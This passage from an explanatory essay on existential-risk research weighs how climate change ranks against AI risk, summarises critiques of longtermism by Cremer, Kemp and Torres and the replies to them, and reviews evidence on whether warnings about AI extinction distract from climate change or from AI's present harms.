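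People can foresee a great deal of harm from warming, but the collapse of civilisation is much harder to foresee because it depends on the last and least certain steps in the chain from heat to failed states. As a remedy, Read hopes society will give up some of its technological power. Such a society would probably not build superintelligence, so it would avoid the danger Yudkowsky fears without solving Friendly AI. But if the change were permanent, Bostrom's 2002 definition would class it as a "crunch", an existential disaster in its own right and one that transhumanists want to prevent.

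### Cremer and Kemp on definitions

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2021) based their criticism in *Democratising Risk* on this kind of conflict. They called the dominant way of studying existential risk the "techno-utopian approach" and said it combined transhumanism, longtermism and a form of utilitarianism that adds up the welfare of everyone who might ever live. Most people do not hold these views. If researchers define an existential risk as the loss of humanity's potential, the definition includes their own idea of a good future, which influences which dangers look important.

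Cremer and Kemp also criticized researchers in this tradition for tending to list separate hazards and ask whether each could cause human extinction by itself. Specialists in ordinary disasters also study how exposed and vulnerable a society is, because the same earthquake can kill a hundred people in one country and a hundred thousand in another. Climate change ranks low when hazards are judged one at a time, since most of its danger lies in making societies more vulnerable. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to study extinction separately from the ethics of what humanity should become. They also wanted a more diverse field and more democratic control over its policy advice, partly because people who believe everything is at stake may support extreme measures.

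The LessWrong surveys support the claim that the community's membership was narrow. In 2011, 89% of respondents were men, 86% were white and about a third were computer scientists. Their average age was 27. Beard and Torres divide the field into three "waves", each with its own definitions, values and methods. They trace the transhumanist outlook to the first wave and regard the later two as complementary to it.

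Changing the definition of existential risk doesn't always move climate change up the ranking. In the 2008 survey, AI drops from joint first to joint fifth if the test is a billion deaths instead of extinction, and climate change would probably rise. But if researchers followed Cremer and Kemp's advice and studied extinction without reference to lost potential, they would stop counting a permanent collapse that left survivors. That is the most plausible way for warming to become an existential disaster, so climate change would rank even lower. A broader membership might also change what the field studies. It could legitimately decide that a billion deaths deserve as much study as extinction, but that decision wouldn't itself change how likely either is.

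### The longtermists' replies

Avital Balwit, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, answered Torres in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*. She complained that Torres had misportrayed longtermism, and on climate change she wanted to separate disagreements about values, facts and terms. The distinction is helpful because people can agree on two of these and still disagree on the third. The disagreement about terms is whether a collapse followed by recovery counts as "existential". The factual one is how likely warming is to cause such a collapse, and the one about values is how much a death today matters compared with a life that may never begin.

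Torres, in *A Harmful Idea*, reprinted Balwit's whole essay with objections inserted and said that it "gets almost everything wrong". Torres also pointed out that Balwit was defending her employer's views, which readers should know but which doesn't make her argument wrong. Another respondent said that Torres had confused longtermism with one technology-loving version of it, but conceded that well-known early supporters had encouraged the confusion.

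Some longtermists have gone further and argued that their own principles require more concern about the climate, because warming lasts so long. If it made life 1% worse for 100,000 years, the total loss would equal a thousand years of human welfare. Longtermists already worry about dictatorships that might last for centuries, so to be consistent they should worry about warming too. Even those who think creating happy new lives is as good as improving lives that people will have anyway might be mistaken, so they should give some extra weight to improving those lives.

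The size of that loss depends heavily on later technology. If people learn to remove the carbon dioxide within 500 years, the same 1% loss adds up to only five years' worth of welfare. A longtermist who expects safe superintelligence soon will therefore find the argument much less persuasive than one who expects slow progress.

Like Baez, these longtermists thought that some neglected climate projects could be as worthwhile as work on AI. They suggested research on geoengineering and on how warming could lead to a wider catastrophe.

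### Whether fear of AI crowds out other worries

After OpenAI released its GPT-4 model in March 2023 and prominent researchers signed warnings about extinction, critics began to say that the warnings themselves did harm. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, called them a "ghost story" that was hijacking the debate about regulation. Most of these critics worried about AI's present harms, such as biased decisions, surveillance and lost jobs. That July, four AI researchers argued in the magazine *Noema* that the warnings also distracted from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They suggested that a frightening new subject can push out old ones because people and institutions can attend to only a few things at once, and people copy each other in choosing what to attend to.

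Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the charge of distraction in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In three experiments, they showed a total of 10,800 people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, and then asked what worried them. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned participants much more in every case. With so many participants, the experiments should have revealed even a fairly small decline in that concern.

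This is strong evidence against one version of the charge, that a person who starts worrying about extinction stops worrying about bias. But reading a few headlines is very different from seeing them for a year, and people's worries don't determine what newspapers cover or how ministers spend their time. The experiments also compared two dangers from AI, so they provide little evidence about whether AI draws concern away from the climate.

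Psychologists have separately studied climate concern through the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which holds that people can only worry so much, so a new worry reduces older ones. COVID-19 provided an unusually good test because it gave almost everyone something new to fear. Evensen and colleagues (2021) questioned the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020, and found no sign that the pandemic had reduced their concern about climate change. Sisco and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses*, found that people who worried more about COVID-19 also tended to worry more about climate change. Attention to climate change did fall, however, with people talking about it less as they talked more about the pandemic.

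If the debate about AI affects people as the pandemic did, they won't care less about warming, but they may have less time to discuss it. The effect would probably be smaller, because a debate about superintelligence is far less disruptive than a pandemic that closes schools.

Late in 2023 Erich Grunewald, who works on AI governance, looked for signs of distraction outside the laboratory by comparing the months before and after the wave of extinction warnings. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as larger dangers. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. But three of the four discussions of risk at the British government's AI Safety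 Summit concerned subjects related to extinction, which fits the charge of distraction.

Grunewald also analysed Google searches. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 of a standard deviation and searches about copyright fell by 0.3. Searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1, and he could not tell most of the other effects from zero. He admitted this was weak evidence, because his model probably left out other things that influenced the searches. Funding for the critics might have grown even faster without the warnings.

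He concluded that the argument about distraction is partly a distraction from the underlying disagreement over whether the danger is real. People object to losing attention to a danger they consider imaginary, but not to one they consider real and urgent. Whittaker and Yudkowsky disagree about how much attention extinction deserves because they disagree about how likely it is.

Grunewald's evidence, like Hoes and Gilardi's, mainly concerns the present harms of AI. It is harder to draw attention away from climate change, because it has ministries, treaties and an industry devoted to it. Even if all of the roughly 1,100 people who worked full-time on AI safety in 2025 had gone into renewable energy instead, they would have added less than one worker for every 10,000 already there. Any competition is more likely to be for the time of heads of government, who may be able to attend only one summit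 in a month.
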